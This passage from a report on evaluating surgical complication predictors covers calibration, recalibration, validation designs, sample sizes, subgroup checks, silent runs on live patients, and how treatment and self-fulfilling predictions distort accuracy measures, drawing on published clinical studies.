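| Predicted risk | Observed rate, intercept −0.5 and slope 1 | Observed rate, slope 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| 14.4% | 9.3% | 14.9% |
| 40% | 28.8% | 31.4% |

Whether miscalibration matters depends on the threshold. The second predictor is badly wrong at 5% and at 40%, but a hospital with a threshold of 14.4% would flag almost exactly the patients it meant to. At a threshold of 5%, the same predictor would miss patients whose true risk is well above the threshold.

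A calibration plot shows how well predictions match outcomes across the whole range of risk. The horizontal axis is the predicted risk, and the vertical axis is the observed complication rate, which a smoothing method estimates from patients with similar predictions. A perfectly calibrated predictor follows the diagonal. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) shows such a plot for a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack, tested on 38,642 patients. The O/E was 1.01 and the slope was 0.72. The curve stays close to the diagonal up to a predicted risk of about 15% and then falls below it, and among patients at very high predicted risk the predictions are 5 to 30 percentage points too high. Doctors would treat those patients as high-risk anyway. The model was accurate between 5% and 10%, where the treatment decision is more likely to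 depend on the predicted risk.

Many researchers plot the averages of ten groups of patients instead of a smooth curve. In the heart attack example, nine of the ten groups had predicted risks below 20%, so the points would have hidden most of the error. Van Calster et al. and Riley et al. also advise against the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which many surgical papers still use. It depends on an arbitrary grouping of patients, and its p-value shows neither the size nor the direction of the error.

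### Existing scores can be miscalibrated too

A hospital should run the same checks on its existing rule if the rule produces probabilities. Schulz, Kirsten and colleagues (2024), in *Hope for the best, but prepare for the worst*, did this for the NSQIP calculator at Leipzig University Hospital. Their 205 patients had lost a great deal of weight and then had an abdominoplasty, an operation to remove loose skin and fat from the abdomen. The calculator predicted that 4.5% of them would have a serious complication, but 20.0% (41 patients) did.

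Chance can't explain a gap this large, since the 95% confidence interval for the observed rate runs from about 15% to 25%. The size of the error also varied by outcome. The calculator predicted that 1.6% of patients would return to the operating theatre, and 18.8% did. To match the observed rates, the hospital would have to multiply the predicted odds by about 5 for serious complications, by 14 for a return to theatre, and by between 3 and 4 for readmission, wound infection and complications of any kind. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may reflect how surgeons operate in Leipzig.

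The study also illustrates the weakness of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The test's p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.78, which would normally suggest a good fit. But the researchers appear to have applied it to new regressions fitted to the Leipzig patients, so it could not detect that the calculator's own percentages were far too low.

### What recalibration can and cannot repair

Recalibration changes the predicted risks to match local results without rebuilding the model. If the only fault is the shift of +0.5, the hospital subtracts 0.5 from every patient's log-odds, and the displayed 15.5% becomes 10% again. If the slope is wrong too, the hospital can recalculate each prediction using the regression equation above with the local values of a and b.

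Ren and colleagues used a more flexible method, isotonic regression, for MySurgeryRisk. It replaces each prediction with the observed rate among patients with similar predictions, while ensuring that a higher prediction never gets a lower corrected risk. It can correct a calibration curve of almost any upward shape but needs more data than a two-number correction. All these methods need only the predicted risks and the outcomes, so a hospital can use them on commercial software whose inner workings it can't see.

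None of them improves the ranking of patients. In Leipzig, the calculator's AUROCs were between 0.60 and 0.64. If the hospital recalibrated it perfectly and flagged the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, it would catch about 31% of serious complications, compared with 20% for a fifth chosen at random. This estimate uses an AUROC of 0.62 and standard assumptions about how the risks are distributed. The calculator doesn't include previous weight-loss surgery, which earlier research links to more complications. Patients with serious complications had also had more tissue removed, but surgeons don't know the tissue's weight before they operate.

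To improve the ranking, a hospital has to add inputs or refit the model, which means estimating new weights for its inputs from local data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries that had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Re-estimating its weights brought the curve closer to the diagonal. But refitting requires data from many patients and effectively produces a new model. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a 2026 review of models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, stresses that any adapted model must be validated again. The hospital should therefore recalibrate or refit the model on one group of patients and test it on a later group.

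A clinic that takes the 20% of patients with the highest predicted risk would see the same patients even if everyone's risk shifted. But it would still need accurate probabilities to judge whether the last few appointments are worth filling, and surgeons would need them to tell patients what to expect.

### Four ways to choose the test patients

Published studies use the word "validation" for tests of very different difficulty.

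| Test patients | What the test can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| A random share of the original patients | Overfitting | Changes over time and differences between hospitals |
| Later patients at the same hospitals | Effects of changes in patients, treatment or record-keeping | Performance at other hospitals |
| Patients at another hospital | Effects of different patients, care and record-keeping | How much performance varies among hospitals |
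| Each hospital in turn, with a model built on the others | How much performance varies within the group | Hospitals unlike those in the group |

A random split is the easiest test to pass, because the two groups of patients share the same staff, coding habits and period. It can also be misleading about calibration. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (2026) describes a model that predicts unusually long hospital stays after repair of an aortic aneurysm. At the hospital where the researchers built the model, its calibration was nearly perfect, with an intercept of 0.005 and a slope of 1.007. At a second hospital, the intercept was 1.633. With an error that large, more than a third of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a long stay. The likely causes include different discharge policies, which a model can't learn from another hospital's records.

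When Ren and colleagues tested MySurgeryRisk on later patients, its predictions for intensive care admission and kidney injury matched the observed rates across the whole range. It overestimated the risks of mechanical ventilation and death among patients with predicted risks above 50%. The thresholds for flagging a patient were 4% for ventilation and 1% for death, so these overestimates would not change who was flagged. But a hospital outside the OneFlorida network can't assume the same calibration.

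### Three hospitals in Japan

In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) ran three of these four tests on the same data. They collected records of 35,702 adults who had planned, non-cardiac surgery under general anaesthesia at three Nippon Medical School hospitals between 2021 and early 2025. The outcome was death in hospital, an unplanned reoperation, prolonged ventilation, new dialysis or an infection within 30 days, and 10.9% of patients had at least one.

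The researchers built a logistic regression and two kinds of boosted decision trees. They made two versions of each, one using 36 inputs known before surgery and one adding seven from the operation and the six hours after it. In the main test, they trained each model on data from two hospitals and tested it on the third, leaving out each hospital in turn. The table gives the range across the three models with 43 inputs.

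| Test | AUROC | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of patients | 0.808 to 0.825 | 0.887 to 0.954 | – |
| Later patients (January 2024 to March 2025) | 0.826 to 0.838 | 1.000 to 1.048 | −0.045 to 0.034 |
| Hospital left out, results pooled | 0.810 to 0.817 | 0.875 to 0.902 | −0.367 to −0.222 |

The tests gave nearly the same AUROCs but different calibration. Models trained on data from all three hospitals were almost perfectly calibrated on those hospitals' later patients, while models trained without a hospital's data predicted risk less accurately there. A hospital that buys a finished predictor will also be using a model trained without its data. It should probably expect larger errors than these, because the three hospitals belong to one university and work under the same payment system.

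Nishino and colleagues interpret the negative intercepts as a general overestimate of risk, which would be correct if they had fixed the slope at 1. Their figures suggest that they estimated the slope and intercept together, in which case the two have to be interpreted together. For the logistic regression (slope 0.899, intercept −0.222), a predicted risk of 11% then corresponds to an observed rate of about 11%, so the model is right on average. A prediction of 40% corresponds to 36%, and one of 2% to 2.4%. These errors would change few flags at a threshold near 10%. The observed-to-expected ratio (O/E), which they did not publish, would have shown whether the model overestimates risk on average.

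Pooling the hospitals also hides differences between them. At the smallest hospital, the larger logistic regression had a slope of 1.238, so its predictions there were not extreme enough, whereas the pooled slope suggests they are too extreme. Both kinds of boosted trees had close to ideal slopes at that hospital.

Only the smaller models can guide referral to a preoperative clinic, because the larger ones need data from the operation. On the left-out hospitals, the smaller models had AUROCs of 0.784 to 0.791 and calibration slopes of 0.885 to 0.921. The logistic regression was within 0.01 of the best boosted trees.

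### When the ranking holds up but the threshold fails

A fixed threshold can perform badly on new patients even if the model still ranks them well. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Postoperative Delirium in Cardiac Surgery*, pooled 28 studies of models that predict delirium, a state of sudden confusion, after heart surgery. Among the studies of adults, 11 tested their model on a random share of the original patients and only one on patients from elsewhere. Pooled sensitivity was 72% in the random splits, while sensitivity in three tests on later patients ranged from 35% to 79%.

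The models could still rank patients by risk in the later-period tests, where their AUROCs averaged 0.85, compared with 0.79 in the random splits. The model with a sensitivity of 35% had an AUROC of 0.877 and a specificity of 96%, so it ranked patients well but flagged very few of them. A model with that AUROC would typically reach a sensitivity of nearly 80% if its threshold were lowered until its specificity fell to 80%. A calibration plot would show whether the threshold was too high from the start or the predicted risks were too low for the later patients.

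The comparison between the two kinds of test is weak evidence on its own, because the models and hospitals differed and only three of the models were tested on later patients. Guo and colleagues also selected the best-performing model from each study, which tends to make the results look better than a typical model's.

### How many patients a local test needs

The precision of a sensitivity estimate depends on the number of patients who have a complication. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, suggest aiming for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 percentage points, or 5 points either side. The number of patients needed is

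n = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ (standard error² × complication rate)

A margin of 5 percentage points means a standard error of 0.05 ÷ 1.96, or 0.0255. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of about 77%, as at Duke, it needs 0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 0.0255², or about 272 patients with a complication. The total number of patients it needs depends on how common the outcome is.

| Outcome | Rate | Patients needed | Time at 5,000 operations a year |
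|---|---|---|---|
| Any complication, patients over 65 at Duke | 16.5% | about 1,650 | 4 months |
| Death within 30 days | 0.5% | about 54,400 | 11 years |

Eleven years is too long for any single hospital to wait. Accepting a margin of 10 points cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, but testing a prediction of death still requires 13,600, so hospitals will usually have to pool their records to do it.

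Comparing two tools needs a different calculation, because the precision depends on how often one tool catches a complication that the other misses. If this happens in a quarter of patients with complications, estimating the difference in sensitivity to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 complications, or 2,300 patients at Duke's complication rate. If it happens in only a tenth, about 150 complications are enough.

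Estimating calibration precisely usually takes more data than estimating AUROC or sensitivity. *External validation of clinical prediction models* simulated tests of a well-calibrated model for blood clots. With 100 events, the confidence interval averaged only 0.09 wide for the AUROC but 0.46 for the calibration slope. With 200 events, the interval for the slope still averaged 0.33. A small study can therefore produce a convincing AUROC and leave the hospital with little idea whether the probabilities are right.

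Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, show how misleading a calibration plot from a small sample can be. They simulated 100 studies of a perfectly calibrated model for patients with covid-19, each with 100 patients. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed rates ranged from about 60% to 100%. They calculated that a reasonably precise estimate of the calibration slope would need 949 patients, including 408 who deteriorated. If a hospital can't get enough patients to estimate the whole curve precisely, they advise it to aim for precision at least around the threshold.

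The hospital can get a sense of that precision by counting complications. Suppose that 300 of its 1,650 patients have predicted risks between 10% and 20%, with an average of 14.4%. If the predictor is well calibrated, about 43 of them should have a complication, though chance variation would usually put the number anywhere from 31 to 55. With the shift of +0.5, the expected number would be about 28, so the hospital would probably notice the error. Staff should choose the range of predicted risks before they see the results, because changing it afterward could hide an error.

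A hospital that only has to decide whether to use the tool may need fewer patients than one that wants to estimate its calibration precisely. Riley (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, estimated how much a larger sample would improve that decision, measured by net benefit, and arrived at considerably smaller samples.

The usual confidence intervals also treat the predictor as fixed, although developing it on a different sample of patients would have produced a slightly different one. In a case study in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026), this source of uncertainty made up 12% of the total uncertainty in one overall measure of accuracy and 78% in the calibration slope. A hospital installing a finished product can mostly ignore this uncertainty because it will use that exact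 version. It matters more if the supplier plans to refit the model regularly.

### Checks by age, sex, ethnicity, procedure and urgency

A predictor can be well calibrated overall but miscalibrated for most of the patients it assesses. Suppose that 800 planned operations have 80 expected complications and 60 observed ones, and that 200 urgent operations have 40 expected and 60 observed. Expected and observed complications both total 120, so the overall O/E ratio is 1. But the ratio is 0.75 for planned surgery and 1.5 for urgent surgery, and a single recalibration of all patients would change neither. The hospital would need a separate correction for each group, or a model that handles urgency better.

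The most useful measures to compare between groups are O/E, calibration near the threshold, and sensitivity and workload at the threshold in use. PPV is harder to interpret because it is lower in groups where complications are rarer. Sensitivity can also differ between groups even when the predicted risks are accurate, because a larger share of the complications in a high-risk group occurs in patients above the threshold. If sensitivity differs, evaluators should check calibration before concluding that the model is unfair.

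Ren and colleagues found that the MySurgeryRisk models had similar or better sensitivity and specificity for women than for men, but similar or worse PPV. The pattern was the same for patients who were not African American compared with those who were. Lower complication rates among women and among patients who were not African American could explain the lower PPV and higher specificity, but they would tend to reduce sensitivity, so they can't explain the whole pattern. AUROC was also similar or better in these groups, so the models may rank their patients slightly better. A hospital using one threshold for everyone needs to know whether a predicted risk of 10% means 10% in each group, and these measures don't show that.

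A tool can perform well in a new hospital overall but poorly for some groups of patients. *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* found that models built at single hospitals performed about as well on other hospitals' patients, especially when heart-surgery patients were left out, but warned that predictions could be poorly calibrated for subgroups. Procedure and urgency deserve particular attention because developers often exclude whole categories of operations. Nishino and colleagues left out heart surgery and emergencies, so their results don't show how well their model works for either. Ren and colleagues found that MySurgeryRisk was less reliable for patients who had minor procedures with intensive monitoring and for those with severely abnormal test results before surgery.

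Small groups are the main practical obstacle. In a test of 1,650 patients, a group that makes up 5% of the total has about 82 patients, of whom perhaps 14 have a complication. The margin of error for sensitivity in that group is about 22 percentage points, and an O/E of 1 would have a confidence interval from roughly 0.6 to 1.6. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take a test of 33,000 patients. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a group is therefore very weak evidence that no difference exists, and the hospital should report the interval instead.

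If the hospital checks many patient groups, some differences between them will look significant by chance alone. It should name a few groups in advance, choosing those where the model is most likely to fail, and check any surprising result in later patients or in another hospital's records.

### How missing records can make a group look safe

All these checks assume that the hospital records complications equally well in every group. Nishino and colleagues had to leave heart injury out of their outcome because the three hospitals did not routinely measure troponin, the blood marker that reveals it. If doctors order such a test less often for one group, that group will appear to have fewer heart injuries.

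Suppose that 16% of patients in some group have a complication but the hospital records only three-quarters of these cases, perhaps because many patients go elsewhere for care after discharge. The recorded rate is then 12%, so a predictor that correctly gives these patients an average risk of 16% will seem to overestimate, with an O/E of 0.75. If the hospital lowers the group's predictions to match its records, a patient with a true risk of 16% will get a prediction of about 12%, which is below the 14.4% threshold. The error is harder to detect in a predictor trained on the same records, since it would have learned the lower rate and would look well calibrated.

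Measured sensitivity can also be misleadingly high. If doctors mainly test patients who already seem ill, the recorded complications will be concentrated among the patients a predictor is likely to flag, and undiagnosed complications will not be counted.

A hospital can check whether complications are under-recorded in some groups by comparing how often each group has the relevant tests and follow-up visits. It can also repeat the calibration check with outcomes that are hard to miss, such as death or a return to the operating theatre, though these are less common, so the intervals will be wider. If a group has as many deaths as predicted but fewer recorded complications, missing records are a likely explanation, and staff should review a sample of that group's notes before lowering its patients' predicted risk.

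## Running the tool silently on live patients, and allowing for the effect of treatment

Stored records make a predictor look better than it would in use, because staff have had months to complete and correct them. The record available to the software on the morning after booking has more gaps. A hospital can test the predictor under those conditions with a silent run, in which the software scores real patients as their bookings arrive but the people caring for them never see the scores. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent runs in pathology, states that the model has to be frozen, meaning that nobody changes it during the run.

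*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent trials published from 2015 to 2025. Most reported AUROC, PPV and similar measures, and far fewer checked the tool's output against a clinical assessment made at the time. The reviewers found no formal guidelines for silent trials, so a hospital has to write its own protocol.

### What changes when the data are live

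When a predictor runs on live patients, some of its inputs can turn out not to be available yet. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes putting a predictor of death in hospital after surgery into live use at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The original model had 58 inputs and the live one had 32. The researchers dropped the procedure code because it became available only after the operation, and the patient's location before surgery because staff sometimes entered "perioperative" for people who had come from a ward or intensive care. They also removed 24 timestamps, which had little effect on the predictions, to save space in the live database.

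The AUROC was 0.925 for the original model and 0.870 for the live one, compared with 0.814 for the ASA class. The missing inputs probably don't explain the whole drop. The original test included outpatients, most of whom are easy to rank as low-risk, while the live test covered only inpatients at the university's larger hospital. From March 2022, ten months into the 32-month run, clinicians could see a list of flagged patients, so most of the run wasn't silent.

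Late data can harm a predictor's performance as much as missing data. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Mind the Performance Gap*, using a predictor of *C. difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital. They ran it silently at the University of Michigan for almost a year, on 26,864 admissions. They then scored the same patients again using records from the research database, which let them separate the effect of the live feed from changes over time.

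| Records scored | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Stored, 2019–20 | 0.778 |
| Stored, 2020–21 | 0.783 |
| Live, 2020–21 | 0.767 |

On these figures, the model performed no worse after a year, but using the live feed lowered its performance by 0.016. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. The Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, showed the opposite pattern and worsened mostly with the change of year.

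The largest problem was medication history. Records took between a day and a week to reach the research database, so the team filled in recent prescriptions from another source. When they replaced the live medication history with the stored version, the AUROC for the first half of the run rose from 0.769 to 0.787. The system also failed to run on 10 of 356 days. In 46 admissions, the live and stored scores differed by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 41 of those admissions had included many days without a score.

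A slow feed can also make a sick patient look healthy. The UPMC predictor, for example, gives a lower risk when a magnesium result is missing, and it can't distinguish a test that nobody ordered from one whose result is late.

Occasionally a model fails completely when it is run silently. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants that had an AUROC of 0.90 on stored data. In its first silent run the AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance. The developers traced the failure to differences in the infants' ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format. After they corrected these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two silent datasets.

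Smaller losses are easy to play down. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts whether a child with heart disease will stay more than three days. Accuracy fell from 88% in an earlier test to 78% on 1,052 live admissions, so the share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, yet the paper describes the results as consistent. MySurgeryRisk did better when Ren and colleagues (2022) tested it on 22,300 operations from November 2018 to September 2020. The AUROCs of its largest random forest fell by no more than 0.03. Their paper doesn't describe that test as silent, and the platform could send predictions to surgeons' phones.

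Stored records can also understate how many flags staff will have to handle, because they often include only operations that took place. At UCLA the software sent scores for 3,858 booked cases, or about four new cases a day, and only 61% of them went on to surgery. These patients were already in hospital, and planned surgery may have fewer cancellations. Scores changed as new data arrived, so the software sent an average of 2.2 per case. A clinic has to decide in advance whether to cancel a patient's appointment if the score later falls.

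### A silent run with the existing methods alongside

The most complete recent example comes from intensive care rather than surgery. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a predictor silently for 90 days on 1,005 patients at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. P-WIN estimates every half hour whether a child is about to deteriorate, defined as needing resuscitation, a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. The researchers compared it with an automated checklist and with the judgement of staff, recorded at meetings every 12 hours where they name the children they are most worried about.

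P-WIN gave between 1 and 24 hours' warning of 73% of the 99 events, compared with 39% for the checklist and 23% for the staff meetings. The researchers had fixed its threshold in advance, at a level that caught 80% of events in stored records. But P-WIN also produced 0.21 alerts per patient per day, compared with the checklist's 0.12. With its threshold raised to match the checklist's alert rate, P-WIN caught 61% of events. About a third of its lead over the checklist therefore came from alerting more often.

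A smaller version with 12 inputs instead of 550 caught 69% of events with the same number of alerts, and the difference from the full model was not statistically significant. A hospital might prefer the smaller version because it has fewer data feeds to maintain. The full system usually took about eight minutes to run, and 18 runs (0.4%) took more than half an hour. Some requests for data failed, and the software then reused the last values it had. Tweedy and colleagues want these failures fixed before clinicians rely on the alerts.

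P-WIN caught eight of ten cardiac arrests, and the checklist or the staff meetings caught the other two. A hospital using P-WIN alone would have missed them. P-WIN caught 83% of events in white patients and 57% in Black patients (p = 0.07). The researchers report no significant bias, but there were too few events to rule out a large difference.

### A procedure for a surgical hospital

The hospital should set the length of the run by the number of complications it needs. In the earlier example that was about 270, which would take about four months of operations. After the run, the hospital has to wait another 30 days for the last patients' outcomes, and longer if it relies on coded diagnoses.

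For each patient, the software should log when it found the booking, when the data arrived and when it produced a score, along with any missing or outdated input. If it produces no score in time, the analysis should count the patient as not flagged, since that is what would happen in practice. Staff should record the existing rule's answer at the same moment, including any override by the surgeon. These paired answers also provide the counts for McNemar's test. In the United States, the hospital will usually need an expedited ethics review and a formal decision on whether the software is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*.

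Clinicians should then review the patients on whom the rule and the predictor disagree. *Development, external validation and integration into clinical workflow of machine learning models* (Kotzé, Lawton and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple version of this check, made with stored records from Leeds. Its model uses only information that British hospitals can obtain live, such as age, medicines and the planned procedure, to predict whether an anaesthetist will put a patient in ASA class III or above.

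| Who rated the patient high-risk | Operations | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2,192 | 111 (5.1%) |
| Anaesthetist only | 1,933 | 52 (2.7%) |
| Model only | 829 | 15 (1.8%) |
| Neither | 10,340 | 18 (0.2%) |

Patients whom only the model rated high-risk died about ten times as often as patients whom neither the model nor the anaesthetist rated high-risk, so the model found some risk that the anaesthetists' ratings missed. However, the death rate was even higher among patients whom only the anaesthetist rated high-risk. Of the patients who died, 52 were rated high-risk only by the anaesthetist and 15 only by the model, so replacing the anaesthetists' ratings with the model's would have missed more deaths than it added. The anaesthetists had an advantage because they examined patients on the day of surgery and had the test results.

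A silent run lets reviewers look into why the predictor and the clinical rule disagree, which death rates alone don't explain. Among patients flagged by only one tool, they can read the notes of everyone who had a complication and a random sample of those who did not. They should see only what was in the record when the software made its prediction, and shouldn't know which tool flagged the patient. For each case they can record whether they would have referred the patient and what the clinic could have done. The review may show, for example, that the predictor keeps missing people whose frailty appears only in a surgeon's letter, a pattern that can't be seen from an AUROC.

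The hospital should also write down its criteria for going ahead before the run starts. The numbers here are invented.

| Measure | Go ahead | Stop and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored on time | 98% or more | Under 95% |
| Flags per week, for a clinic with 50 places | 50 or fewer in most weeks | Over 60 in most weeks |
| Sensitivity at equal workload | Clearly above the rule's | Below the rule's |
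| Complications among patients near the threshold | Within the range expected by chance | Outside it |
| Severe complications that only the rule caught | No common pattern | A type of patient the predictor misses |

If the results fall between the two columns, the team needs a longer run. If the team changes the model, the new version needs its own run, because the team used the first one to find the faults. *DEPLOYR* (2023), which describes Stanford's system for running models on live records, recommends basing the final decision on results from the silent run rather than on stored data.

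### How existing care distorts the comparison

Treatment can distort the comparison even in a perfect silent run, because complications depend partly on the care patients receive, and clinicians are still using the existing rule to decide who gets extra care.

Suppose the rule flags 100 patients who would each have a 30% risk of complications with routine care. The clinic prevents a third of these complications, so 20 patients have a complication instead of 30. Anyone estimating these patients' risk from the records would get 20%. The ten patients whose complications the clinic prevented would count as false positives, although the rule exists to find patients like them.

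Now suppose the predictor would choose 100 different patients, each with a 25% risk. They don't currently go to the clinic, so 25 of them have a complication.

| Who goes to the clinic | Complications in the rule's 100 | Complications in the predictor's 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30 | 25 | 55 |
| The rule's patients (as recorded) | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| The predictor's patients (after a switch) | 30 | about 17 | about 47 |

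If the hospital switched to the predictor, it would have about two more complications than it has now, even though the predictor finds 25 complications on the recorded figures and the rule finds 20.

A predictor trained on these records would have the same fault. It would learn that the patients the rule flags have a 20% risk, so with a threshold of 25% it would leave them off the list. They would then lose their extra care, and their risk would go back up to 30%.

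To estimate how many complications treated patients would have had without the care, the hospital can divide their recorded complications by 1 − e, where e is the share of complications that the care prevents. If e is ⅓, for example, 20 recorded complications correspond to 20 ÷ ⅔ = 30 without the care. The hospital rarely knows e, but it can try a range of values and check whether the predictor still outperforms the rule.

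At Duke, the model caught 36 more complications than the expert criteria. If the criteria caught 100 that the model missed, the model caught 136 that the criteria missed, and every patient flagged by the criteria received extra care, the model's lead would disappear once that care prevented more than about 26% of complications. Treatment probably distorted the comparison much less than this, because the criteria flagged 54% of older patients and Duke's clinicians had room for only 35%.

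The Philadelphia comparison may have the same weakness. If staff acted on a warning from the checklist or a meeting and prevented a cardiac arrest, that warning counted as a false alarm. Warnings could also look more accurate than they were, because a doctor worried about a child may put in a breathing tube sooner, and an unplanned breathing tube was one of the events the researchers counted.

Treatment also distorts a predictor's own results once it is in use. Wingert and colleagues warn that if clinicians prevent deaths among flagged patients, the predictor will appear to have become less accurate. Recalibrating it to the new death rate could then stop it from flagging those patients and end the care that was keeping them alive.

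### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

The opposite can happen when a prediction of a poor outcome leads doctors to withhold treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that wants to offer radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and treats only the patients predicted to live longest, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would help most.

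Take an invented example of 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones, all of whom used to have radiotherapy. Sixty of those with slow tumours and 40 of those with fast ones survived for six months. After the change, only 20 of those with fast tumours survive that long, so 20 more patients die. The model's AUROC nevertheless rises from 0.60 to 0.71, because survival now differs more between the two groups. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful policies could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1 without unusually large treatment effects.

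Whether a change in AUROC is good or bad news depends on who was treated before.

| Before launch | After launch | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the care | High-risk patients get it | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody gets the care | Only high-risk patients get it | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody gets the care | Only low-risk patients get it | Harm | Benefit |
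| Nobody gets the care | Low-risk patients get it | Benefit | Harm |

A preoperative clinic that opens for flagged patients fits the top row, so a falling AUROC there could mean the clinic is working. The table assumes only two kinds of patient, in a constant mix, and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. Most hospitals already treat some patients, so they can't read the answer directly from the table.

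A calibration plot, by contrast, would show that something had changed in the radiotherapy example, because the model predicts that 40% of patients with fast tumours will survive and only 20% do. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after launch only if it leaves treatment unchanged, or changes it only for patients on whom treatment has no effect, so steady calibration is not evidence that a tool is helping.

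It doesn't rule out harm in practice either. The proof covers a simple case, and with many kinds of patient, harm to some could cancel out benefit to others with the same predicted risk. Recalibration can also hide harm. If the hospital updated its model on the new records, the model would correctly predict 20% survival for patients with fast tumours and so be well calibrated, but those patients would still be denied a treatment that works.

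In surgery, a high predicted risk might persuade a surgeon not to operate, or an intensive care team to give its last bed to someone else. A patient who never has the operation does not appear in a database of operations, so nobody can use it to tell whether the decision not to operate was right.

### Separating risk from the effect of care

The easiest step is for staff to record, during the silent run, who was referred to the clinic, who attended and what was done for them. This shows how many of the patients flagged by the rule received extra care, and so how much treatment could distort the comparison. It doesn't show how well the care worked, because doctors give more of it to sicker patients. At UCLA, anaesthetists reported taking some action in 35 of 260 cases, and those patients had longer stays and more complications than the others. Wingert and colleagues caution against drawing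 conclusions from this, and the most likely explanation is that the patients were sicker to begin with.

A more ambitious step is to define the risk under a stated treatment policy, for example "the chance of a complication within 30 days if the patient has routine care and no clinic visit". Researchers include the clinic visit as an input when they build the model, then set it to "no" for everyone when predicting. If it works, the 100 patients in the example get a predicted risk of 30% instead of 20%. *AI as an intervention* recommends a related method, off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed a different rule.

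Both methods need either large trials with detailed patient data, or records that contain every important reason why some patients were treated and others weren't. A surgeon's impression that a patient looks frail is often such a reason, and often isn't written down. The methods fail if the rule sends every flagged patient to the clinic, because no similar untreated patients are left to learn from. The hospital also can't check a prediction about untreated risk against the outcomes of patients it treated.

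Randomisation avoids these problems. If the clinic is full, the hospital could hold a lottery for places among the patients whom only one of the two tools flags. This would measure both their risk without the visit and how much the visit reduces it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favour giving the tool to some randomly chosen clinicians and not to others. Both designs need many patients, since detecting a fall in complications from 30% to 20% takes about 290 in each arm. An ethics committee may also object to a lottery that takes places away from people who would get them under the current rule.

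## Testing whether the tool improves care and outcomes

Nobody acts on the predictions during a silent run, so even a perfect result can't show whether the tool would help patients. A prediction can prevent a complication only if a clinician sees it, believes it and changes the patient's care, and the new care works.

Suppose 100 patients are going to have a complication and none of them would otherwise get extra care. The predictor flags 70 of them. Clinicians see the flag for 56 of those patients (80%), believe it for 39 of the 56 (70%), and change the care of 31 of the 39 (80%). If the extra care prevents a quarter of those 31 complications, the predictor prevents about 8 of the original 100.

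With these invented figures, raising the predictor's sensitivity from 70% to 77% would prevent less than one more complication, while persuading clinicians to act on every flag they believe would prevent about two more. Most of the benefit may therefore be lost after the prediction is made, which a comparison of sensitivities would not show.

### Seeing and believing the prediction

Singapore General Hospital has used a predictor called CARES-ML in routine care since 2023. It estimates the risk of death within 30 days and of an intensive care stay longer than 24 hours. Thai and Lum (2026), in *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)*, interviewed 27 nurses and doctors who had used it at the hospital's preoperative clinic. The clinicians thought it was promising for ambiguous cases but of little use in routine ones, where its estimates mostly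 matched what they already knew.

Staff said in interviews that the display was fragmented and that they could not tell which inputs had produced a score. They also had little evidence that the tool improved outcomes, which made them trust it less. Even when they accepted a score, they were often unsure what to do about it or whose job it was to act. Interviews with 27 people can't show how often each problem stopped a patient from getting extra care, but hospitals could fix several of these problems without changing the model.

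Periop ORACLE, a randomised trial, tested whether machine-learned predictions make clinicians better at judging risk. Anaesthesiologists and nurse anaesthetists in a remote "control tower" at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis reviewed patients' records early in surgery. Software randomly assigned each review to include the predictions or not. The clinicians then rated the patient's risk of death within 30 days and of acute kidney injury within seven days, on a five-point scale from very low to very high. *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* (Fritz, King and colleagues, 2022) describes the design.

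*Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports results for 5,071 patients and 89 clinicians. The table gives agreement as a weighted kappa, which is 0 when two sets of ratings agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they match perfectly.

| | With predictions | Without | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model, death | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.13 (0.10 to 0.17) |
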